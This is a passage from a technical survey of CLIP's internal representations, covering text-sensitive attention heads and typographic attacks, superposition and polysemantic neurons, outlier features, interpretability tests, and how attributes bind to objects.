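CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings given to its text encoder. It picked the right string from 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. CLIP is very unlikely to have learned the random strings as whole words, so it must represent letters or groups of letters to some extent.

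The researchers then trained two matrices to project CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings into smaller spaces, one that keeps spelling and one that discards it. To discard spelling, training pulls the embedding of a photograph towards that of the same photograph with a word printed on it, and away from that of the word itself. To keep spelling, it does the reverse. A penalty on

$$\|\mathbb{I}-WW^{\top}\|$$

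keeps the directions selected by the matrix $W$ close to right angles and equal in length. This limits how far the projection can reshape the embeddings, so that it mostly selects directions that CLIP already has. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet photographs and on matching pictures of strings to text.

| Test | Original CLIP | Spelling kept (64 dimensions) | Spelling discarded (256 dimensions) |
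|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photographs with a printed string | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Pictures of real words | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Pictures of random strings | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that spelling separates cleanly from the processing of natural images. This describes the first projection well, since its 64 dimensions are enough to recognize written words and contain almost nothing usable about objects. The second projection separates the two less cleanly. It removes nearly all ability to match written words, but it recovers only 8 of the 24 points lost to printed text, and it loses 6 points on ordinary photographs. Some of the unrecovered loss may come from text covering part of the object, which no projection can undo.

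### Attention heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later looked for where written words enter the embedding. They printed a wrong category name on ImageNet photographs and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer of several OpenCLIP transformers, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, whereas information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half. By the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in every model.

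Attention blocks generally raised the probes' accuracy and MLP blocks lowered it, so the researchers looked for attention heads that carry the word to the class token. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on that strip. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they then blocked each head's contribution to the class token, and kept the block if it made attacks less effective and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. This procedure selected 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and at most 10.1% of the heads in any model.

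To test whether these heads cause the misclassifications, Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's attention to itself in them at $\alpha$ and scaled its attention to the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them.

The researchers also blurred all the text that a detector could find. In ViT-B, printed words cut accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9%. Blurring raised it to 68.5% and blocking the eight heads raised it to 66.8%, so these heads account for most of readable text's effect on the prediction. In the larger ViT-G, blurring raised accuracy from 46.7% to 79.6%, but blocking heads raised it only to 68.8%, so written words probably also reach that model's embedding by other routes.

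Blocking the heads in ViT-B also cut its accuracy on a separate word-recognition test from 55.5% to 25.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly. The heads are therefore important for reading but hardly needed for recognising objects. In unaltered photographs, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B also attended more to patches containing watermarks or copyright tags, so the response isn't limited to artificially added words.

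It is less certain that such heads recognise words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of individual heads, then scored each head by how strongly its learned directions depend on patches with text. Scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14, so the heads respond to script whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border predicted which heads would matter in an attack about as well as text did. Some of that model's "reading" heads may therefore simply attend to the edges of the image, where the researchers had placed the text.

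This is compatible with the probes' success at identifying the word, because a head may attend to anything that looks like writing and copy whatever information the patches there contain, including which word it is. The choice of heads matters in CLIP. In each of five models, suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy under attack by more than suppressing any of 20 random sets of the same size, although in the largest model the margin over the best random set was only 0.2 points.

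The evidence from vision-language models is much weaker. Liu and colleagues switched off text-sensitive heads in the image encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 while the models answered questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose slightly for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but did not change for InternVL3.5. Switching off these heads was clearly better than switching off one random set of heads only on the hardest questions. The language model may itself be biased towards written words, so a wrong answer does not have to come from the encoder.

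### Is a "pizza" unit detecting food or a word?

Suppose the images that activate a neuron most strongly are of pizza boxes, menus and restaurant fronts. Nearly all of them contain both the food and the word "pizza", so labeling the neuron "pizza" leaves unclear whether it responds to the food, the word or both.

Varying the food and the word independently would separate their effects on the neuron. Let $a_{fw}$ be the neuron's average activation, where $f$ is 1 if the food is present and $w$ is 1 if the word is present. Then $a_{10}-a_{00}$ measures the response to the food alone, and $a_{01}-a_{00}$ measures the response to the word alone. A neuron with activations $a_{00}=1$, $a_{10}=2$, $a_{01}=8$ and $a_{11}=9$ mostly detects the word, although the images that activate it most would all show pizza.

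The images without the word "pizza" should have scrambled letters or an unrelated word of the same size in the same place. Otherwise $a_{01}-a_{00}$ also includes any response to writing in general and to the loss of whatever the word covers. Words such as "plaza" and "pepperoni" can then help distinguish a response to spelling from one to meaning. Pasted words may look unnatural, so it also helps to erase the word from real photographs and compare the result with that of erasing another area of the same size, as Lin and colleagues did.

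Automatic measures of interpretability can be wrong in the same way as a person looking at top examples. The clarity score, for example, is the average CLIP similarity between the images that most activate a feature. A high score is meant to indicate a single visual concept. Liu and colleagues found that unrelated photographs with the same printed word can also score high, because CLIP places them close together.

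One study used low clarity scores to find text-sensitive heads in ViT-B/16. On unaltered images, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the heads' measured effect under attack. The correlation fell to 0.17 when words from a set of only five were printed on the images. When the study used DINOv2 instead to measure the similarity of the same top images, the correlation was 0.52 without the words and 0.59 with them.

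Images that are close together in CLIP's feature space but far apart in DINOv2's may therefore share only a written word, or they may share an abstract concept, as the images that activate CLIP's "accident" feature do. Telling these cases apart still requires removing the text.

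## Why one neuron or direction carries several concepts

Some CLIP neurons respond to one concept in different forms, such as pizza and the word "pizza". Others respond to unrelated things, and one explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### Storing more concepts than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than this by using directions that overlap slightly. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity that averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.04 for $d=512$. Ten thousand random directions form about 50 million pairs, and only a few hundred of these have a cosine similarity above 0.2 in absolute value. A network could therefore give each of 10,000 concepts its own direction, nearly at right angles to almost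 all the others.

The cost appears when an image contains several concepts at once. Suppose the activation vector is the sum of the directions $\mathbf{v}_k$ of these concepts, each with a strength $s_k$. Reading concept $i$ with a dot product gives

$$\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\sum_k s_k\mathbf{v}_k=s_i+\sum_{k\neq i}s_k\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_k).$$

The second term is interference from the other concepts. Each adds or subtracts about 0.044, and because the signs vary, these contributions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of concepts. Twenty other concepts at strength 1 typically shift the reading by $\sqrt{20}\times 0.044$, or about 0.2.

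With a threshold of 0.5, the network would then correctly classify more than 99% of absent concepts as absent. But if it represents 10,000 concepts, the remaining errors would amount to about 60 false detections per image. There would be about 1,300 if 100 concepts were active, and almost none if five were. Superposition works only if each image contains few of the concepts that the network can represent. Training can improve on random directions, for example by letting two directions overlap more when their concepts rarely appear together.

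Each neuron's axis is a direction in this space. If the concept directions were random relative to these axes, every neuron would respond slightly to thousands of concepts and strongly to none. But Goh and colleagues found individual CLIP neurons easier to interpret than random directions. This is probably because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes it useful for concepts to line up with the axes. No such function follows the matrix that produces the final embedding, so there is less reason to expect the embedding's coordinates to match concepts.

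### Counting concepts in CLIP and in classifiers

In *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) counted how many concepts can be read from single directions of the final layer. They used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, textures, colours and materials.

The researchers took their directions from the matrix that turns an image's final vector into scores for the ImageNet categories. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly each affects the scores. For every direction and concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without the concept and ranked them by their position along the direction. They then calculated the average precision, which is 1 if all the images with the concept come first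 and about 0.5 for a random order. They counted a direction as encoding a concept if this value was at least 0.9, and a model as encoding a concept if at least one of its directions did.

The table gives the number of concepts for CLIP models as trained, for OpenAI's CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and for classifiers of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

| Image encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on other collections | OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned | ImageNet classifier |
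|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 507 | 647 to 652 | 311 | 418 |
| ResNet-101 | 489 | 604 | 323 | under 400 |
| ViT-B/32 | 689 | 672 to 676 | 557 | 559 |
| ViT-B/16 | 702 | 672 to 733 | 555 | 635 |

CLIP encodes more concepts than the classifier in every row, though the gap is modest for ViT-B/16. Most concepts are common to all three kinds of OpenAI-based comparison. For ViT-B/16, 516 concepts are common to all three and only 77 are unique to the original CLIP.

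Crabbé and colleagues first took a high concept count as a sign of robustness to new kinds of photographs, but dropped the claim in a later version of the paper, *Interpreting CLIP*. Their own figures fit the claim poorly. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 encodes fewer concepts than the classifier but has an effective robustness of 8 points, against less than 1 for the classifier. The ResNet-50 trained on 15 million Flickr images encodes 652 concepts, far more than OpenAI's, but has a third of the effective robustness of OpenAI's model. They dropped the claim after experiments with CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs and their original Flickr text. These models encode many concepts but are not robust. Their high count suggests that captions contribute to the number of concepts even when the images stay the same.

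### Do more concepts make directions more polysemantic?

The researchers also inferred that storing so many concepts makes CLIP's directions polysemantic. They measured this by the average number of concepts per direction, which ranged from 3.0 for OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16.0 for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. Across the 12 CLIP models in the original study, the number of concepts a model stores and its average number per direction have a rank correlation of about 0.96.

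This support is weaker than it seems because both counts use the same 0.9 threshold, so anything that makes concepts easier to separate raises both. The ViT-B/16 with 16 concepts per direction has 512 directions and encodes 733 concepts, so the average concept passes the threshold in about 11 directions. If each concept passed in only one, there would be an average of 1.4 concepts per direction. Most of the 16 therefore come from counting the same concepts in several directions, rather than from having more concepts than dimensions.

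Concepts that share a direction can also be related. Crabbé and colleagues point out that Broden has no duplicate concepts, but many of its concepts are closely related. The three best matches for the most important direction in OpenAI's ResNet-101 were "moon bounce", "inflatable bounce game" and "ball pit". For both of OpenAI's ViT-B models, they were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". A direction that represented only bouncy castles, or only surfaces full of holes, would produce such a list without being polysemantic.

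The wording of captions also matters. Three ResNet-50 models were trained on the same ImageNet photographs with different text. The model trained with titles and the one trained with titles and descriptions both averaged 10.5 concepts per direction, while the one trained with titles, descriptions and tags averaged 4.5. The cause is unclear, and some of the difference may be chance because there was only one model for each type of text. Still, the difference is larger than the one between OpenAI's ResNet-50 (3.0) and the Flickr-trained one (6.4), even though only the text changed.

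It is plausible that CLIP's directions are more polysemantic than those of ordinary classifiers, but the concept counts don't establish this, mainly because the published averages cover only CLIP models. The directions were also chosen for their effect on ImageNet scores, so even a network with one neuron per concept could have singular directions that mix many concepts.

### Outlier features

CLIP's final layer has another property that complicates reading it. A few coordinates, called outlier features, are far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured them with kurtosis,

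$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

where $h_i$ are the coordinates of one image's activation vector and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. Raising to the fourth power makes the result very sensitive to extreme values. It is about 3 if the coordinates follow a normal distribution. Averaged over ImageNet's test images, it was 32 to 81 for OpenAI's four models and 7 to 25 for the other CLIP models, but only about 3 to 4 for the ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning on ImageNet brought CLIP down to between 3 and 5.

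A single coordinate holding about 40% of a vector's squared length (measured from the mean) would produce a kurtosis of 81 in 512 dimensions. If that coordinate had the same sign in every image, it would add roughly 0.4 to the cosine similarity of any two images. Two CLIP embeddings can therefore be highly similar because they share an outlier coordinate, even when the images have little in common.

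In the zero-shot models, outlier features occur alongside one direction that affects the classification scores much more than the others. This direction tends to encode textures, and after fine-tuning it encodes more concrete things, such as tennis courts or mountain passes. Removing the least important 80% of directions hardly affects CLIP's robustness, but the later version of the paper found that fine-tuned models and ordinary classifiers also keep their accuracy after such pruning. This weakens the earlier idea that the dominant direction helps explain CLIP's robustness. Nobody has established why outlier features arise. Language models have them too, so they may come from the way large networks are trained and have little to do with images or captions.

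### Neurons that join similar words

CLIP's conjoined neurons suggest that concepts can come to share a neuron because their names have letters in common, whereas superposition predicts sharing because there are too many concepts. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, which all begin with the same letters. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and the words "actor" and "velociraptor" end in the same three letters. Each neuron also responds to pictures associated with its words. According to Goh and colleagues, the concepts overlap superficially in one respect and then spread out in several directions.

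They contrast these with a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats' heads and to the fronts of cars. They concluded that this neuron detects two unrelated things, rather than a shared feature such as a pair of shiny round shapes, because feature visualization produced a complete cat's head, with whiskers, and separately the metal and corners of a car.

Goh and colleagues offer several explanations for the conjoined neurons. They may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as very large type. Sharing a neuron may also let the model pack concepts more efficiently, as in superposition. Or the links may be coincidences, because with so many concepts and so many ways for two to resemble each other, some pairs are bound to look connected.

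Researchers could test the first explanation on a CLIP model saved at many points during training. A neuron that began as a detector of the letters "Phil" should respond to those letters before it responds to pictures of Philadelphia or Manila. If the explanation is true, some polysemantic neurons are a by-product of learning to read, and a larger network would not necessarily avoid them.

### Scoring polysemanticity automatically

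Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, compared CLIP with an ordinary classifier directly. For each neuron, they collected 15 image patches and asked GPT-4o to describe each patch in three words, preferring objects and properties that recur across the set. A second language model merged descriptions with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of description $i$ and there are $P$ different ones, the score is the normalised entropy

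$$H=-\frac{1}{\log P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}p_i\log p_i,$$

apart from a correction for neurons with very few descriptions. A score near 1 means that no description dominates. People asked which of two neurons was more polysemantic agreed with the score in 75% of 300 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

CLIP's ResNet-50 scored higher than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. However, the patches came from ImageNet, and Yu and colleagues warn that its images don't match CLIP's training data. For example, ImageNet has no Spider-Man category, so the top 15 patches for a Spider-Man neuron might be an assortment of spiders, masks and red-and-blue clothing. The researchers also suggest that CLIP's neurons cover a wider range of meanings because its training data did. Their comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

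The score can be high even when a neuron's descriptions all fit the same scenes. One neuron in an ordinary ResNet-152 scored 0.81, although it mostly responded to sharks in water and its descriptions included "shark", "water" and "blue". The results also depend on how patches are chosen. Deeper ResNets looked more polysemantic when Yu and colleagues chose patches by their relevance to the classifier's decision, but less polysemantic when they chose them by activation.

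### How well people can predict a unit

In a human test of interpretability, Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets, and the newer architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, a 2014 network also known as Inception v1. They designed the test partly to check whether larger networks are easier to interpret, since having more neurons might reduce their need for superposition.

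In both CLIP models, people understood units in later layers much better than those in earlier ones, a difference that the average doesn't show. This trend was far weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Large-scale training may therefore make the last layers easier to understand and the first ones harder. The difference between layers helps explain why Goh and colleagues, who sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, found most of them interpretable.

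Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, later replaced the participants with an automatic measure that correlates well with their answers. According to Colin and colleagues' summary of that work, models differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable units they have, and these units are linked to superposition. Two models could therefore differ in average interpretability even if their typical neurons are equally clear.

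Colin and colleagues also found that comparisons between models depend on how well people can guess the answer without informative examples. With uninformative examples, people were right only 53.6% of the time for a ViT-B/32 and 60% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 had the higher original score, 83% to 80%, but subtracting these baselines puts the ViT-B/32 ahead.

Their newer test avoids the problem by asking people to click on the part of a new image where a feature is active. A score of 50 is chance. CLIP scored 79.7, about the same as DINOv3 (79.6), below a classifier of the same size (86.0) and above DINOv2 (71.0). Features confined to small areas of the image were easier to locate and describe, although this pattern is based on only six models.

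Captions are unlikely to be the cause of CLIP's lower score, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 also score below the classifier. Superposition doesn't fully explain it either, because the units in this test were features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate superposed concepts, though perhaps imperfectly. Like the automatic comparison, the test used ImageNet images. It also selected the features that mattered most for ImageNet predictions, and that selection probably favours a model trained on ImageNet's categories.

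### Why a polysemantic neuron can look clean

Most neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer can have a plausible label and still respond to many other things. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for its main concept, which appears in 100 of a million images, and every image adds interference with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 95% of the images with activations above 0.9 contain the concept, but the share falls to 29% for those above 0.7 and less than 2% for those above 0.5. The neuron would therefore seem to respond to one concept if someone looked only at its strongest examples, but to a mixture if they also sampled weaker ones.

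The same calculation explains some of the sharp drop in accuracy when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, starting with those at the 99th percentile of activation. In the example, an image at that percentile has an activation of about 0.47 and almost certainly doesn't contain the concept. Each ImageNet category makes up only about 0.1% of the images, so a neuron devoted to one category would run out of matching images well above the 99th percentile. Failing the harder test therefore shows that people can't predict a unit's weaker responses, but it doesn't show that the unit has several main subjects.

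## How attributes are encoded and why they come apart from their objects

The embedding of a photograph of a red bicycle has to represent both the colour and the object. The simplest way to do this is to add a vector for "red" to a vector for "bicycle", and CLIP's embeddings come fairly close to such sums. A scene with several objects also requires binding, which means representing which attribute belongs to which object. A sum of attribute and object vectors does not contain this information.

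### Embeddings as sums of concept vectors

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested how well sums describe CLIP's text embeddings. They call a set of embeddings decomposable if the embedding of attribute $a$ with object $o$ is always

$$\mathbf{u}_{a,o}=\mathbf{u}_0+\mathbf{u}_a+\mathbf{u}_o,$$

where $\mathbf{u}_0$ is the average of the whole set. Changing "red" to "blue" must then shift the embedding in the same way for a bike as for a house.

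The best-fitting vectors are averages. For example, the vector for "red" is the average embedding of all the phrases that contain "red", minus $\mathbf{u}_0$. Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words, because they are not the embeddings of actual words. Averaging removes meanings that depend on a particular noun. The phrase "a green house" can suggest a greenhouse, but the ideal word for "green" stands for the colour.

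To measure how much information the sums lose, the researchers classified photographs from MIT-States, each labelled with one attribute and one object. Comparing a photograph with a caption for every possible pair requires 28,175 text embeddings, and this method identified the right pair 7.7% of the time. Using ideal words requires only 360 vectors and identified the right pair 11.5% of the time. On a collection of shoe photographs, ideal words did slightly worse than full captions (10.8% against 12.4%). The sums therefore lose little of the information in the captions, although both methods usually got the pair wrong. Each label describes a single object, so the test doesn't involve binding.

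Recognising concepts in new combinations may also require image embeddings to be sums of concept vectors. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves this for linear classifiers that learn concepts from some combinations and recognise them in all others, provided their predictions don't depend on which combinations they learned from. Under these conditions, different concepts must also vary at right angles. The proof covers concepts with two values each. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, the researchers found this structure only in part, but it was stronger where classifiers generalised better to new combinations.

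Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) extended the test to synthetic images of two coloured animals in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red zebra", by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. The sum of a scene's two object vectors explained 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, and vectors for separate concepts ("red", "zebra") explained 71%. Both figures account for each object's position in the scene. Without position, they fall to 75% and 30%. Position matters here because a vector for "red on the left" already ties the colour to a place, which an unordered list of concepts does not.

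Captions don't seem necessary for this structure, since object vectors explained 86% of the variance in DINOv2, which was trained without them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a different pattern for objects combined with backgrounds. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, the combined embeddings are closer to sums of object and background vectors than they are in supervised and image-only encoders. However, the paper's score compares unit vectors, and such a score can be high because all of a model's embeddings share a large common component.

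### What a sum cannot record

Suppose an image shows an orange square and a blue triangle, and its embedding is the sum of the concept vectors for orange, square, blue and triangle. If the two shapes swap colours, the sum stays the same. The two scenes therefore have identical embeddings, and comparing them with a caption or applying a probe gives the same result for both.

Binding also fails if only the text embeddings are sums. Let $s$ be the dot product of an image embedding with the embedding of a phrase. Then for every image,

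$$s(\text{orange square})+s(\text{blue triangle})=s(\text{blue square})+s(\text{orange triangle}).$$

The two correct phrases can't both score higher than the two wrong ones, however much information the image embedding contains. Trager and colleagues prove a related result about probabilities. Text embeddings are decomposable exactly when the model treats attribute and object as independent, given the image. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a picture of one orange square, but it is false when both shapes are in the picture, because knowing that a phrase is about the square then determines the colour.

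A small addition to the sum would be enough for binding. Suppose each embedding also contains a vector for every attribute-object pair in the scene, with a weight of $\varepsilon$, and that all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The image then has a similarity of 1 to the correct caption, and its similarity to the swapped one is

$$\frac{4}{4+2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$ this is 0.98. At CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, the difference makes the correct caption about seven times as probable as the swapped one. An embedding can therefore be almost entirely a sum of concepts and still support binding, as long as the image and text encoders use the same directions for the pairs.

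### Why matching captions seldom requires binding

The best-known early evidence that CLIP treats captions as unordered bags of words comes from the ARO benchmark, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In one of its tests, the model must choose between a correct caption and a copy with two attributes swapped, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The captioning model BLIP reached 88%, so the images contain enough information for the task.

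The researchers also shuffled the words in captions and found that CLIP was only slightly worse at matching them to images. Contrastive training uses the same kind of matching. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP has to pick the right caption from tens of thousands, nearly all about other things, so recognising the separate concepts is usually enough.

A swapped caption in the batch would change this. If the model rated it as similar to the image as the correct caption, the correct caption's probability would be at most one half, which adds about 0.69 to that image's loss. But if only one image in 10,000 has a swapped caption in its batch, the average loss rises by about 0.00007.

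Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding similar images and captions with swapped words to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes. On relations such as "the horse is eating the grass", it scored 81%, compared with 63% for CLIP.

Some of the gain on attributes may come from having seen the correct pairings in training. According to *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, 79.8% of ARO's correct attribute captions overlap with attribute-object pairs in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the swapped ones. A model trained on COCO can therefore do well on ARO by choosing "open door" over "crouched door" without using the image. In the paper's synthetic tests, nine CLIP models became less accurate as more of the pairings were new.

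Near-miss captions may also be insufficient when captions leave out too much. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) trained CLIP on synthetic data with controlled captions. Larger batches and deliberately created near misses did not produce reliable binding. Binding was worse when captions contained few attributes, were incomplete or described only the most noticeable object, and almost perfect when the data had none of these faults. This is plausible, because training on a caption such as "an orange square and a triangle" does not reward the encoders for recording the triangle's colour. The omissions that make CLIP favour objects over attributes thus also make binding harder to learn.

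### Probes find binding where captions fail

ARO compares images with text, so a failure could come from either encoder or from the alignment between the two. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) separates these possibilities using three synthetic datasets of two-object scenes. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, PUG:SPAR has animals in four colours or materials, and PUG:SPARE has animals in eight colours.

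They first asked CLIP to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They then trained linear probes on the image embeddings and, separately, on the text embeddings, each to predict the attribute of one kind of object, such as the colour of the cube. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that were absent from the probes' training data, although each object on its own could appear there. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for CLIP with an added linear map.

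| Dataset | Correct caption chosen | Image probe | Text probe | Correct caption chosen, with linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 51 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

CLIP scores close to chance on the captions, but the probes recover nearly every attribute. In PUG:SPAR, blue and grass-covered animals always stand on the left and red and stone ones on the right, so a probe can infer the attribute from the animal's position. The result for PUG:SPARE is the most convincing because that dataset was designed to remove this shortcut.

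Guessing among CLEVR's eight colours would be right 12.5% of the time, but a probe with an unordered list of the scene's colours would be right 56% of the time, because it could pick one of the two, and in an eighth of the scenes they are the same. Koishigarina and colleagues also tested a bag-of-words control by training new encoders to report a scene's attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP does better than both controls, but the text result shows that an encoder can retain a good deal of binding even when training doesn't reward it.

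As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, the accuracy of image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while that of text probes stayed above 80%. Part of the decline comes from stricter scoring, since a scene may contain several cubes and the probe must predict all their colours.

In another test, called conjunctive search, each image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. Neither colour nor shape alone distinguishes the red sphere from the other objects. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's zero-shot classification and a classifier on an untrained encoder were both near chance. An encoder could also solve this task by counting colours and shapes exactly, because images with a red sphere have one more red object than cubes,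 but such precise counting is unlikely with 35 objects.

### A linear map between the two encoders

If both embeddings contain binding but in different directions, a fixed transformation might line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix $A$ that acts on the text embedding before the comparison:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot A\mathbf{y}.$$

The map, called LABCLIP, was trained with CLIP's contrastive loss, using swapped captions as extra wrong answers. It has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in the full model. It raised accuracy on the swapped captions to at least 94% on all three datasets.

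The probes' weights help explain why the transformation works. The two encoders represented much the same pairings, but in largely different directions. Before the transformation, the weights for reading attributes from images and from text had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20. Afterwards, the similarities were 0.65 to 0.78.

On the three synthetic datasets, the map did almost as well without the extra swapped captions. These datasets have so few colours and objects that ordinary batches probably already contain many near misses. On ARO's photographs the extra captions mattered more, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues' explanation would predict.

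Gains on photographs were smaller. A map trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's attribute test from 63% to 69%, close to NegCLIP's 71%, and on its relation test from 63% to 82%. It also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%, so improving binding this way somewhat weakens recognition of single objects.

### Extractable information and used information

A probe shows what someone can extract from an embedding, which may differ from what the model uses. CLIP uses an image embedding by comparing it with text embeddings, and on the swapped captions its accuracy is close to chance. CLIP therefore mostly doesn't use the binding that the probes find.

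A probe can often identify the objects in a scene even when the image encoder is untrained. Uselis and colleagues probed two-object scenes and counted a scene as correct only if the probe ranked both objects above every absent one. Accuracy was 96% for CLIP's image encoder and 71% for an untrained encoder of the same design. An untrained network still turns different images into different vectors, and a probe can learn to use those differences, so the 25-point gap is better evidence of what CLIP learned than the 96% alone.

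The same researchers also altered the embeddings directly. Subtracting the vectors for the two objects in a scene reduced the probe's accuracy from 96% to 1%, while subtracting those of other objects had little effect. The untrained encoder's accuracy also fell to zero when its object vectors were subtracted. The researchers also exchanged one object's vector for another's, and in CLEVR the edited embedding was always closest to that of the intended new scene. These experiments locate the binding information using probes and comparisons between images, so they don't show that CLIP uses it when matching an image to text.

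Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a representation $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about which objects $O$ are in a scene. As a share of the original uncertainty, this is

$$\beta=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)},$$

where $H$ is entropy. Their main test used images with 18 objects, each combining one of eight colours with one of eight shapes. From DINOv2's class token, a linear probe recovered only 14.3% of the binding information, and almost none beyond what follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present. A quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of entries, recovered 44.9%. A probe that could draw on all the patch vectors recovered 92.2%.

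The near-perfect linear probes for two objects may therefore not carry over to crowded scenes. A quadratic probe can detect whether "orange" and "square" occur together by multiplying a reading for one by a reading for the other. CLIP compares an image embedding with a text embedding using a dot product, which can't multiply two such readings, so some binding information may be impossible to read out with any caption.

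Huang and colleagues also tested CLIP on the class token combined with the average of the patch vectors. In scenes with up to seven colours and seven shapes, probes recovered 47.7% of the binding information beyond the colours and shapes from CLIP and 41.8% from DINOv2. On one set of labelled photographs, DINOv2 did better, with 47.0% to CLIP's 39.9%, so training on captions gave CLIP no consistent advantage in binding.

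### A general rule or a collection of pairs

Koishigarina and colleagues' map fails to recognise new attribute-object pairs such as "brown cube", even though knowing what each word means should be enough. When certain pairs were left out of the training scenes, its accuracy on them was 1.29%, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP did no better. Swapped captions may make the problem worse, because a held-out pair can appear in training only as part of a wrong answer.

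Uselis and colleagues found the same weakness in the image embeddings. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects, then tested them on objects absent from training. The predicted embeddings mostly had the right individual concepts, but object recognition never exceeded 20%. Each pair of concepts seems to have its own vector, which can't be derived from its parts in any simple way. Two encoders can produce matching vectors for pairs in their training data but not for new pairs, which would explain why the binding in images doesn't match the binding in text.

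*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is unavoidable and offers a proof that no space based on cosine similarity can represent both basic image content and attribute binding. For basic content, it requires an image to be more similar to the names of the objects it contains than to other names. The proof then places the embedding where it best satisfies this requirement, which is at a plain sum. But the requirement only concerns the order of the similarities, and a sum with a small extra term for each pair also meets it.

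Experiments support this objection. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, with swapped objects among the wrong answers. The encoders recognised new objects almost perfectly once training covered about half of the possible objects when there were 400, or about 30% when there were 2,500 or more.

The successful encoders combined concepts partly by multiplication. Multiplying the vectors for "orange" and "square" entry by entry gives a distinct vector for the pair, and the same rule works for pairs that never appeared in training. When the researchers applied the formula that described these encoders well to CLIP, object recognition was near zero. A shared space can therefore support binding attributes to objects, but CLIP's training did not produce a general rule for doing so.

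### Reading a scene from its concepts

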